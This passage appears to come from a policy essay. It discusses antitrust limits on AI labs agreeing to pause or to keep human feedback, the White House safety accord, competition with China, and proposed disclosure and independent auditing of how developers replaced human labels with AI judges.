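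Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, had gone through the law that June. Courts weigh most agreements between competitors by their benefits and harms, but they ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output without looking at the reasons. He compares three kinds of pause:

1. Each company decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure. This carries little legal risk because there is no agreement.
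2. Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still holds back another's product.
3. The companies formally agree to pause together. A court might condemn this outright.

An effective agreement needs firm commitments, a way to verify them and penalties for cheating, but an antitrust plaintiff would use these same features to prove that the agreement existed. Good intentions may not be a defence. When an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger public safety, the Supreme Court called the argument a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute.

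A joint promise to keep human review would restrict companies less than a pause, since each could still release whatever it liked. Companies in many industries agree on safety standards. But if the purpose is for everyone to accept slower feedback, a plaintiff could argue that the companies had agreed to delay their products, and their lawyers would have to take that claim seriously.

A promise to keep using human feedback would also be hard to define. If it required a certain number of human labels, a developer could comply by paying contractors to approve an AI judge's verdicts, and some contractors would use a chatbot without telling anyone. A duty to test each AI judge against careful human judgement and publish the result would be harder to satisfy with superficial work. It would also take much less time, so developers would gain less by breaking it.

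Felstead thinks legislation would be the cleanest solution, because a company that obeys a statute isn't conspiring. The government has preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September, six AI companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

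The administration objects to slowing down because of competition from China. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), a Treasury official says, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." An American rule on feedback would leave DeepSeek and Moonshot AI free to automate. How much this matters again depends on how long the rule would delay American developers. A delay of six weeks per model for every American developer would help Chinese developers noticeably, but a delay of one week probably wouldn't.

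### What disclosure would identify the cause

Outsiders could say much more about why feedback was automated if developers published what share of each model's labels came from people, AI judges and automatic checks for each type of task. It would also help to know when each AI judge came into use, how well it had matched people by then, and how long the checks took compared with the original plan.

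The dates matter most because they would let researchers see what developers do after a rival releases a model unexpectedly. Such a release doesn't make human labels more expensive or tasks harder to judge. Suppose a developer had planned to check a new automated judge on 4,000 labels over two weeks, but cut this to 1,000 labels in three days just after a rival's release. One case might be a coincidence, but if similar cuts regularly followed rivals' releases, competition would be the obvious explanation.

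Unexpected news can also reduce competitive pressure. OpenAI's rivals learned on 28 September 2026 that GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't coming in October. If any of them then spent longer on their own checks, that would be stronger evidence for the rivalry view than a chief executive's remarks about racing.

Other events isolate the effect of annotator supply from that of competition. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after the breach in spring 2026, which suddenly left it with fewer experts without changing its competitors' release dates. If Meta handed more judgements to AI in the following months, scarcity would be a better explanation than rivalry. To test whether tasks had become too hard for people, researchers would need to know how often annotators missed planted errors, and whether developers first automated the tasks where annotators missed the most.

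Developers would be reluctant to publish such records while they were fresh, because a breakdown of labels by task reveals what a company is working on. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives another reason for caution, which is that rivals may take more risks if they learn exactly how close they are to each other. Publishing a year late would largely avoid both problems. The AI model would be several versions out of date by then, but the order of events would be just as informative.

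Someone independent would have to confirm the records. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, who would have access much like an employee's and would assess how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. Anthropic has begun working with some. Such evaluators could see how many people checked an AI judge, and for how long, without the company having to show its instructions or labels to a competitor.
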